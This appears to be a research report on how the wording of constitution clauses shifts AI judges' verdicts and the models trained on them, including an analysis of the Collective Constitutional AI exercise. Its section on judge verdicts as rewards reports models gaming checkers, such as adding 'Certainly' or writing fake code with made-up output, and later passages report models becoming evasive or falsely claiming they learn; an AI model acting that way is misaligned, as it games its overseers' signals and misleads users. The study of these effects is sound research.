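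Mehrabi and colleagues had judges translate an answer into English within the prompt and then rate it. All four judges agreed less with human raters than when they rated the original answer under English instructions. For Gemma, the correlation fell from 0.406 to 0.331. The judges were rating translations, and retranslating a clumsy sentence can repair the fault they should notice. Translating answers before judging them poses a similar risk for constitution clauses about politeness or condescension, because translation can easily change an answer's tone.

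Fu and Liu took a majority vote of three open models. The vote was more consistent than the least consistent model in eight of ten tests, but more consistent than the most consistent model in only two. A trainer who can find out which judge is most consistent would usually do better to use that judge alone, which also means running one model instead of three.

Nobody appears to have tested a vote across translations of the same clause. A vote would work best if the versions had independent errors, but translations of one English text are likely to share its errors. A vote can also overrule the correct version. If people drafted a clause in Yoruba and its English and French translations both lost part of the meaning, the two translations would outvote the original.

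Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades made them slightly more consistent across languages in all four of Fu and Liu's comparisons, with kappa rising from 0.25 to 0.32 in the best case. More detailed grading rules gave no such benefit, and combining them with explanations lowered kappa from 0.32 to 0.22 on question answering. Explanations also have a drawback for preference labels, since Bai and colleagues noticed that they push the label probabilities close to 0 or 1.

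Adapting each clause to its new setting addresses the problem of meaning most directly, but it takes the most expert time. In Hisada and colleagues' project, a language model did most of the drafting and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, but physicians still had to review all of them. Local versions also make it harder to keep the constitution uniform. When a clause differs between countries on purpose, different verdicts don't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong.

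## Do wording effects on labels reach the trained model?

Wording effects can reach the trained model, but this depends more on which labels change than on how many. Random errors weaken what the model learns, and more data largely makes up for them, but errors that always fall on the same kind of answer teach the model a wrong preference. No published experiment appears to have trained models on labels from differently worded clauses with the same meaning. The best evidence comes from experiments where researchers deliberately reversed labels or verdicts.

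### The same number of errors, two different results

Suppose a share p of labels favours answer A over answer B, and each label then flips with probability e. A label for A survives with probability 1 − e, and a label for B becomes a label for A with probability e. The observed share for A is therefore

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

With p = 0.80 and e = 0.09, this gives 0.09 + 0.82 × 0.80, or about 0.75. The preference is weaker but still favours A. Subtracting 0.5 shows why:

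observed share − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

As long as e is below 0.5, random flips shrink the preference without reversing it.

Now suppose that 9% of the pairs are about health, and the drafter wants the assistant to give general medical information. A new wording leads the judge to reverse every label on those pairs and no others. The table compares this with random flips, assuming that 80% of the original labels on each subject favour the answer the drafter wants.

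| | Random flips | Health labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels reversed | 9% | 9% |
| Share for the wanted answer, health | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Share for the wanted answer, other subjects | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Score gap learned, health | +1.08 | −1.39 |
| Score gap learned, other subjects | +1.08 | +1.39 |

The score gaps are the log-odds of the observed share q, ln(q ÷ (1 − q)), which a preference model learns if it fits the labels perfectly. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the same result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate preference model. Across the whole dataset, about 75% of labels favour the wanted answer in both cases, so the overall share doesn't distinguish the two.

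More data helps only with the random flips. Suppose a model follows the majority of the labels on similar health pairs. Going from five labels to fifty cuts the chance that the majority is wrong from about 11% to almost zero with random flips, but raises it from 94% to almost 100% with the reversed labels.

A trainer who knows the rate of random flips can also undo the weakening, since (0.746 − 0.09) ÷ 0.82 = 0.80. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO whose loss includes a similar correction, also dividing by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate. But if the trainer mistakes the reversed health labels for random noise, the correction moves their share from 0.20 to 0.13 and makes the error worse.

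### Training on reversed preference labels

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random and patterned errors in preference training. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's human preference data after flipping some of the labels. They flipped labels at random in one condition, and in the other chose pairs by the length of the answers to make the labels favour shorter ones. The table shows how often the trained model favoured the right answer in test pairs. Dr. DPO is a method designed for noisy labels, and GAPO is the paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs on which the model's preference is fragile.

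| Method | Type of flip | No flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 57.0% |
| DPO | By length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO | Random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| Dr. DPO | By length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | Random | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 59.8% |
| GAPO | By length | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels by length hurt DPO more than flipping 40% at random. DPO's accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the flip rate rises, so the individual figures are rough, but all three methods did worse with length-based flips than with random ones at every rate. Dr. DPO's accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it had learned the planted preference for short answers.

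Random label errors can also make the trained model worse. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random for a larger model, Mistral-7B, its win rate on an instruction-following test fell from 32.1% to 25.1% under a common training method. The flipped labels were also hard to find. Of the fifth of pairs that GAPO weighted least, 30% had flipped labels, compared with 20% of all pairs, so most of the labels in that group were correct.

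A consistent labelling error can be harmless if it doesn't change which answer is preferred. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded labels, which record how much better one answer is than another. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised to 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them. Systematic shifts along the grading scale had almost no effect, which would make sense if they rarely changed the preferred answer.

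### When the verdict is the reward

Errors can do more damage when a judge's verdicts go straight into reinforcement learning, as they do with rubrics, because the model can learn to produce answers that trigger those errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability may depend on the correct verdict but on nothing else about the question or the answer. They trained two small models on sums with decimals, where a program can verify every answer, and planted errors in the program.

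| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Moderate random flips | Slower, with a similar final accuracy |
| Correct answers fail if they use a common formatting mark | Slower, until the model stops using the mark |
| Wrong answers pass if they are nearly right | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" passes | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Any answer containing "python" passes | Accuracy collapses |

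*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports that the model solved 85.6% of problems after training with an accurate checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. With the "Certainly" error, the model added that word to mostly correct reasoning, whereas with the "python" error it learned to write something that looked like code and make up the output. Egashira and colleagues stress that the error rate at the start of training did not predict the damage, because a rare error becomes common once the model learns to trigger it.

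A clause could create a similar loophole. If its wording leads the judge to pass any answer that recommends seeing a doctor, the model may learn to add that recommendation to every answer. But the judge would probably have to pass such answers reliably, since the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

The survey also describes an experiment in which negating the rubrics cut a model's score after training from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out lowered it gradually. Because negation changes the meaning, this shows that an error in the text can affect the trained model, but it doesn't show that rewording a criterion without changing its meaning would do the same. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and training exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps.

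Some systematic errors do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied software tests that let some wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The wrong programs looked like real attempts to solve the problems, so the model had no obvious trick to learn.

Claims that training tolerates a lot of random error also need some caution. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. A related Qwen model gained 21.4 points on the same test after training on completely random rewards, possibly because it had seen the problems before. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and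 most of the tasks were mathematical. These results are only a rough guide to clauses about respect or caution, which have no answer key.

### Which kind of error does wording cause?

The label changes that come from rerunning the judge are fairly close to random, although they fall mostly on close calls. The effect of a clause's wording is more likely to be systematic, because the same text is used for every label. If a phrase makes the judge rate one answer about medication lower, it will probably do the same to the next. Even ordinary label errors tend to cluster. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that these errors are more common on complex or ambiguous questions and that reward models tend to memorise them.

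In Weng and colleagues' policy test, flips were often towards "unsafe" with irrelevant metadata and towards "safe" with safe-first wording or a lenient policy. Flips caused by equivalent rewrites also clustered by subject. GPT-5.4-mini was most sensitive on operational and ethical risks, Claude-Haiku-4.5 on privacy and operational risks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on unauthorised access. Some of these groups had as few as 15 records, so the pattern is tentative, but it resembles the reversed health labels more than random flips.

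Different judges mostly flipped on different records, but a single judge usually labels the whole dataset, so its peculiarities won't average out. The policy test can't measure how consistent those peculiarities are, because each record got its own rewrites, whereas a trainer would use one wording throughout.

Label changes that all go in one direction can reverse a close preference. Suppose 55% of labels favour answer A. If 9% of all labels flip at random, A's share is still 54%. If 18% of the labels for A flip and none of the labels for B do, about as many labels change, but A's share falls to 45%.

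However, a tilt towards "safe" doesn't necessarily favour one answer over another. If a judge wrongly passes bad answers at rate f and wrongly fails good ones at rate g, the expected reward is

f + (1 − f − g) × correct reward

where the correct reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. Many training methods compare each answer with others to the same question, which cancels the constant f. The false passes then only weaken the signal, unless they are more common for some kinds of answer than for others. Weng and colleagues' figures on direction don't settle this, because they count flips and not how the tilt differs between rival answers to one question.

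An experiment on preference models could. One would label the same pairs under wording A, under wording A again and under an equivalent wording B, then train a preference model on each set:

effect of wording = disagreement between models A and B − disagreement between the two A models

Disagreement is the share of new pairs on which two models prefer different answers. Training each model several times would average out the randomness of training, and splitting the results by subject would reveal reversals that don't show up in the overall figure. The existing comparisons don't isolate wording. Kundu and colleagues' preference models differed only in their clauses, but those clauses differed in meaning. Kyrychenko and colleagues found a reversal after fine-tuning, but the clauses they compared also differed in meaning.

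### Drawing from several phrasings

As an early remedy, Bai and colleagues drew one of sixteen clauses for each comparison and found that this made the preference model more robust. Many of the sixteen were similar, general statements about harm, so they worked partly as different phrasings of one idea. Kundu and colleagues cited the robustness result when they wrote four clauses for each trait.

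The draw helps because the preference model never sees the clause, so when similar pairs are labeled under different phrasings, it learns roughly the average. In this invented example, the right share of labels favoring answers with medical information is 0.70. In the last column, all four phrasings also contain the word "professional", which makes the judge less likely to favor medical information from a chatbot and lowers every share by 0.25.

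| Phrasing | Own quirk only | Own quirk and shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The quirks cancel out, but the shared bias remains and reverses the preference. If b is the shared bias, s the typical size of an independent quirk and K the number of phrasings, the typical error of the average is

√(b² + s² ÷ K)

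With b = 0.05 and s = 0.10, the error is 0.11 with one phrasing, 0.07 with four and 0.056 with sixteen. Adding more phrasings cannot bring it below 0.05.

Training with several clauses hasn't always prevented models from picking up unwanted habits. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, their models told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts, even though they used sixteen clauses. Kundu and colleagues' humanity-only assistant became evasive, although its labels came from nine phrasings. Overtraining and the choice of questions probably contributed, so these cases don't prove that the clauses shared a bias.

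Phrasings are also not fully independent if one person or model writes them all. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. Close paraphrases could overlap just as much. A drafter can reduce the overlap by varying the features known to bias verdicts, such as by putting the exception first in half the phrasings and last in the others. Nobody appears to have tested how well this works for training, and Weng and colleagues leave averaging over equivalent policies to future work.

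Comparing the phrasings can't reveal a bias they all share, so a trainer needs some labels from people who know what the clause is meant to achieve. A hundred such labels on health questions would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to notice that the judge's average is 45% when it should be 70%. Preventing the error from affecting training takes more accurate labels than detecting it. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using an accurate checker at every tenth training step stopped accuracy from stalling, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step.

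## What does this mean for clauses written by the public?

Members of the public write their proposed chatbot rules for other people to read, so somebody usually has to edit them before an AI judge can use them to compare answers. In a large public exercise that Anthropic helped run, the editing shifted the meaning of several statements in ways that could change the judge's verdicts, but the researchers did not measure the effect. A drafter can measure it by having the judge compare the same answers under the original and edited versions, then asking members of the public to decide the cases where the verdicts differ.

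### From 1,127 statements to 75 clauses

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. They selected participants to represent the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but kept only people who already knew something about generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

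The researchers turned these into a constitution in five steps:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also removed rules that training on a constitution can't implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".
2. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted.
3. The researchers ranked the statements by how widely both groups agreed with them, and kept the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas.
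4. They merged statements that overlapped.
5. They rewrote the results as instructions, nearly all beginning "Choose the response that".

The score in the third step is the product of the two groups' agreement rates:

consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

The lowest score that made the list was 0.723, which takes about 85% agreement in both groups (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225). This is considerably stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The larger group had nearly two-thirds of the participants. If 95% of that group and 40% of the other agreed with a statement, about 76% of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.38.

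The researchers chose the cut-off to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought their training methods would be more likely to work on a similar text. They would have included more public statements if the company's constitution had been longer.

The researchers also wrote some of the "public" text. They seeded the platform with 21 example statements, and at least nine of these survive in the final 75 clauses, alone or merged with others. One of them, about being "least threatening or aggressive", has exactly the same wording as a clause in Anthropic's constitution. The researchers considered it unlikely that the examples made a material difference, because there were 275 statements in the end. Participants voted for the surviving examples and rejected others, such as one that the AI should obey the user, so they accepted the researchers' wording, though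 they might not have chosen it themselves.

### How editing changed the statements

The table shows some statements as people submitted them, next to the clauses they became. Huang and colleagues give the first pair as an example. The other pairs are based on their list of merged statements and the text of the constitution, and the last match is only probable.

| Submitted statement | Final clause, after "Choose the response that" | What changed |
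|---|---|---|
| "AI should be respectful" | "is most respectful" | Very little |
| "Never sexually harass" | "is least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" | Conduct became users' perception of it |
| "The ai should not hurt humans" | "least encourages users to hurt or harm themselves or others" | Harm by the AI became harm by users |
| "present a warning perhaps to always do outside research" | "most encourages the user to look to other sources" | "Perhaps" became "most" |
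| "balanced information that reflects both sides of the political spectrum" | Gives balanced, objective information that "reflects all sides of a situation" | Politics became every subject |
| "provide facts, and all possible solutions to questions" | "is most grounded in facts", and as accurate as possible | The request for all solutions disappeared |
| "Ai should not lie" | "is as truthful as possible" | A ban became a matter of degree |

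Some of these losses are harmless because another clause contains the same idea. For instance, a separate clause favours the response least likely to cause harm, which preserves the idea that the AI should not hurt anyone. The change from "perhaps" to "most" is more serious. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Two answers give the right time, but one adds that the user should check other sources. The clause favours that answer every time, although the person who proposed the rule only suggested that a warning might be useful.

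The rewriting removed differences in strength. People wrote "must", "should", "never" and "perhaps", and nearly all of these words became "most", "least" or "as possible". The change to the verbs may matter little, since softening "must not" to "should avoid" had only small effects in the policy test. But removing "perhaps" also removed a limit on when a warning is appropriate.

The template also turned statements about the AI into statements about a single response, so it can reward a response for claiming a quality the AI lacks. One clause prefers the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". A chatbot doesn't normally learn from its conversations, so a response can satisfy this clause only by talking about improvement. When the researchers asked the model trained on the public constitution whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said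 it became smarter with more data. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution said it could not learn in this way.

Another clause favours the response that is "least scary". Its proposer may have meant that the AI itself should not frighten people. When asked for a scary story about death, the trained model refused, while the other model told one. Huang and colleagues link both replies to the relevant clauses. This is plausible, but two of them had designed the prompts to bring out differences between the models, and single replies can't establish the cause.

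Merging raises a different problem, because nobody voted on the merged text. If 85% of people agree with one statement and 85% with another, between 70% and 85% agree with both. With three such statements, the share who agree with all of them could be as low as 55%. The clause against racism and sexism combines three statements, about what the AI says, what it encourages and whether it discriminates.

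Merging also changes how often each subject comes up in training. About 70 overlapping statements became 34 clauses. If each of the other 41 clauses came from a single statement, about 112 statements went into the constitution. Ten of them (9%) were about objectivity, and they became four of the 75 clauses (5%). Because one clause is drawn at random for each comparison, merging would reduce objectivity's share of the labels from 9% to 5%. Huang and colleagues merged the statements because people may have repeated an idea without seeing that others had already proposed it. That is a fair reason, but repetition can also be a sign that people care about something. The researchers acknowledge that they gave every clause equal weight even though some probably mattered more to people.

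The researchers describe the choice of cut-off, the merging and the rewriting as threats to the claim that the constitution represents the public's views. To limit their own influence, three people merged the statements independently and settled disagreements by consensus, and they changed the wording as little as possible. The researchers recommend testing how sensitive the results are to such choices, but did not do so themselves.

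### How the trained model differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. The two were about equally good at general knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, which the public constitution addresses explicitly.

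The standard model came out 22 points ahead on the Elo scale for harmlessness, which the researchers call only just statistically significant. On the usual scale, a gap of 22 means that raters would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−22 ÷ 400)) = 0.53

The public model was more likely than the standard model to answer factual questions whose answers some people dispute. For example, it explained at length why the moon landings were real, while the standard model responded that it had no view. But the public model declined to answer political opinion questions more often. Huang and colleagues attribute both differences to the public's emphasis on objectivity.

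These differences come from the whole constitution, so we can't tell from them how much the editing contributed. About half of the ideas in the two texts overlap, and the rest differ in substance. To isolate the effect of the editing, one would have two teams independently edit the same public statements, then train a model on each version. The training prompts may also have hidden some effects. Both models were trained on the same prompts, which were designed to draw out harmful replies. A clause such as "Choose the response that is most creative" probably had little useful influence on the replies to these. The researchers suggest that prompts tailored to the public's clauses might have been better.

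### Voters respond to wording too

Wording can also influence the vote itself. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied how people rate the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent and compared each person's ratings of the two. In 70.8% of the 281 comparisons, the ratings differed by at most 15 points, but in 16.7% they differed by more than 30.

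The largest average difference was between two requests for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor. The one that mentioned "ignoring alarms" averaged 79.6, and the one that mentioned suppressing "automatic shutdown mechanisms" averaged 64.7. One person rated them 100 and 0. In a separate survey of 15 people, rewording two requests moved the average ratings by 17.7 points, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant.

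Not all of this is a wording effect, because people, like judges, also contradict themselves on identical text. One participant in another dataset scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues did not subtract this noise from the 16.7%. Noise is unlikely to move an average by 15 points, though, because random errors mostly cancel out. A better objection is that ignoring an alarm is not quite the same as disabling a shutdown system.

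Ghafouri and colleagues measured ratings of requests, not votes on clauses. They argue that the problem extends to the principles behind constitutional AI, which seems likely but is untested. They also point out that people can read the same word differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another, and practical to a third. Nearly everyone could therefore vote for "as helpful to the user as possible" without agreeing on what the chatbot should do.

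A clause's wording can affect the judge's choices in ways its supporters did not have in mind when they voted for it. Participants in the public exercise proposed both "The AI should tell the truth" and "Ai should not lie". Someone might support the second to prevent fake news stories. Suppose a user asks whether a poem is ready to send to a magazine. Answer A truthfully praises two images but leaves out the weak ending, while answer B mentions both. A judge applying the edited clause, which asks for the response that is "as truthful as possible", would plausibly choose B. A judge applying the ban on lying has little reason to prefer either, since neither answer contains a lie. The edited clause would therefore make the chatbot more candid about poetry, which was not the voter's aim.

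Huang and colleagues have published their voting data, so it would be easy to test how framing affects voters. Many near-duplicate statements received separate votes before the researchers merged them, so one could compare agreement with "tell the truth" and "not lie" directly. The comparison should use people who voted on both, because each participant voted on only a fraction of the statements.

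### Verbatim, rewritten or generated?

The simplest way to handle lay text is to use it unedited. A compliance check can use "AI should never control humans" as it stands. For comparisons between answers, a trainer could put the statement inside a fixed instruction, such as "Choose the response that better follows this rule:", so that the judge still sees the words people voted on. Bad spelling is probably not a serious obstacle, since the published public constitution contains "provies", "uers" and "decieve" and the training still produced a capable model. Repetition and vagueness are larger drawbacks, because a verbatim list would keep all ten statements on objectivity and leave the judge to interpret each one.

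Experts or models can fix both problems by rewriting the clauses, but this risks the shifts shown in the table. Automatic rewriting like that tested by He and colleagues makes verdicts more consistent, but it aims for agreement between interpreters rather than faithfulness to what the public meant. Another option is to help people write better rules themselves. Petridis and colleagues built ConstitutionMaker, an interactive tool for writing principles for chatbot prompts. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that Petridis's team did not test how well those principles steer a model trained on them, so it is unknown how useful the tool is for writing training clauses.

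The third approach generates clauses from people's reasons. *Beyond Preferences* introduces a method called Grounded Constitutional AI, in which a language model turns written reasons into candidate clauses, software groups similar ones, and the model summarises the most central clauses in each group. Half of the final clauses come from reasons people gave for preferring one answer to another, and half come from general statements of what people want from AI.

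Annotators' reasons are valuable because their choices alone are ambiguous. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two answers politely ask for an explanation. The annotator preferred the longer one and wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive, so the right clause is about tone. The choice alone would have suggested a clause in favour of detail.

The method still edits what people wrote. One participant asked for an AI that is friendly, shows them nothing vile or unethical, remembers what "I like and don't like", and is always respectful. The model split this into three general rules about what AI should do, so a personal wish became a rule for everybody. The request for respect disappeared, perhaps because the model treated it as part of friendliness.

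In a survey, 51 people compared a ten-clause constitution made this way with one inferred from choices alone:

| Question | Preferred the reasons-based constitution | Preferred the choices-only constitution | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| For personal use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For governing AI in the US | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Better moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| More coherent | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| More acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

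This clear preference probably has more to do with subject matter than with the use of reasons. The choices-only constitution is almost all advice on style, such as using paragraphs and giving detail. The other also covers accuracy, harm and bias, and at least some of those clauses come from the general statements, which the choices-only method did not use. Every comment that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the constitution that included them. The survey did not compare either constitution with people's original words.

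The researchers also trained a small model on each constitution. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the reasons-based model's answers and 37% of the other model's. On the social bias test that Huang and colleagues used, the two models scored almost identically, even though only one constitution had a clause about bias. Since a clause on a subject evidently doesn't guarantee a measurable change, the public model's lower bias may not be due to particular clauses.

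*Beyond Preferences* presents its constitutions only as candidates that stakeholders should discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model, because it scores clauses that the public has never seen. The same requirement makes sense for clauses that experts have rewritten.

### Checking one lay clause

A check can start from the statement about "both sides of the political spectrum". The numbers here are invented.

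1. Write several versions. One puts the original words inside the fixed instruction. Two are close paraphrases, such as "Choose the response that gives a fairer account of both the left and the right." The last is the clause from the public constitution about "all sides of a situation".
2. Collect 300 pairs of answers to realistic questions on politics, science, personal disputes and everyday tasks.
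3. Have the judge rule on every pair twice under each version, with the two answers always in the same order.
4. Count the flips between the original and each other version, and subtract the average rerun noise of the two.
5. Show people the pairs on which the versions consistently disagree, and ask which answer the rule should favour.

| Version | Flips against the original | Rerun noise | Excess |
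|---|---|---|---|
| First paraphrase | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| Second paraphrase | 7% | 4% | 3 points |
| "All sides of a situation" | 13% | 4% | 9 points |

Treating the counts as independent samples gives standard errors of about 2 points. The paraphrases could therefore be equivalent to the original, but the last version clearly isn't. Suppose the last version flipped 39 verdicts, and for 24 of those pairs the original and the last version each gave a consistent verdict across runs. Those 24 pairs are worth showing to people, because the other 15 may be noise.

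In one pair, a user asks whether the moon landings were faked. Answer A explains the evidence that they were real, and answer B gives equal space to the doubters. The judge prefers A under the original rule, since the question has no left and right, but prefers B under the broader "all sides" clause. In another pair, a user complains that their partner wants to move to a different city. Answer A takes the user's side, and answer B describes both partners' concerns. The judge picks A when given the original rule, which doesn't apply here, and B when given the broader clause.

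If people choose A on the moon landings and B on the quarrel, neither version of the clause is right. The drafter could propose "Choose the response that fairly presents the main views where informed people disagree" and test it on new pairs. People decide which answer in each pair is better, which is easier than judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the drafter looks for wording that leads to the same choices.

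The person who wrote the statement shouldn't decide alone, because hundreds of others may have voted for it. That person may also be impossible to find if the exercise was anonymous. A panel of 15 people drawn from both opinion groups would be more practical, and a decision could require broad agreement in each group, as the original vote did. Some cases should appear twice so that the drafter can measure how consistent the panel's judgments are.

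The panel should also see some pairs for which every version led to the same verdict, since all the versions may share a fault. If that verdict is wrong for 10% of these pairs, a random sample of 16 has an 81% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

### What it costs, and whether it betrays the vote

Running four versions of a clause twice on 300 pairs takes 2,400 calls to the judge, or 180,000 for a constitution of 75 clauses. At 600 tokens per call and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that costs about $108. If 15 human panellists each spend a minute on each of 40 cases, a clause takes 10 hours of their time, or 750 hours for all 75. At $15.50 an hour, the minimum wage that Huang and colleagues cite for their raters, the panel costs about $11,600.

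This is a small sum for a company that trains large models, but a lot for a community group. A cheaper procedure would run the automatic test on every clause and convene the panel only for those with a clear excess. This would miss faults that all versions of a clause share, so the panel should still look at a few agreed cases from the remaining clauses.

The more fundamental objection is that editing a clause to suit the AI judge changes what people agreed to. They voted for one sentence, and someone replaced it with another because the judge responded better to it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the responsibility of invoking "democratic legitimacy" for a model's values. A panel of 15 doesn't fully answer the objection, because it could overrule a thousand voters, and whoever selects the test questions influences which problems the panel sees.

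Leaving the voters' words untouched doesn't guarantee that their decision is respected, because the judge whose verdicts train the model may read those words in a way the voters never imagined. For example, voters who wanted balance on politics could end up with a chatbot that gives equal time to moon-landing deniers. The objection to editing is strongest when nobody discloses or checks the edits.

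A reasonable compromise is to keep the voted statement as the official text and publish the judge's version beside it, with the disputed cases and the panel's decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that constitutional AI is easier for the public to understand and debate because its principles are in plain language. The public has that advantage only if it can read the text the judge uses. If the panel's decisions change the scope of a rule, for example by extending it from politics to personal disputes, the new wording should go back to a full vote.

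Some of these problems would be easier to prevent than to repair. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour when they propose rules, and letting them discuss the statements instead of only voting. Someone who sees the two answers about the moon landings before voting can say whether "all sides" includes the deniers. But the examples could influence the vote as much as the wording does, so different participants should see different ones.
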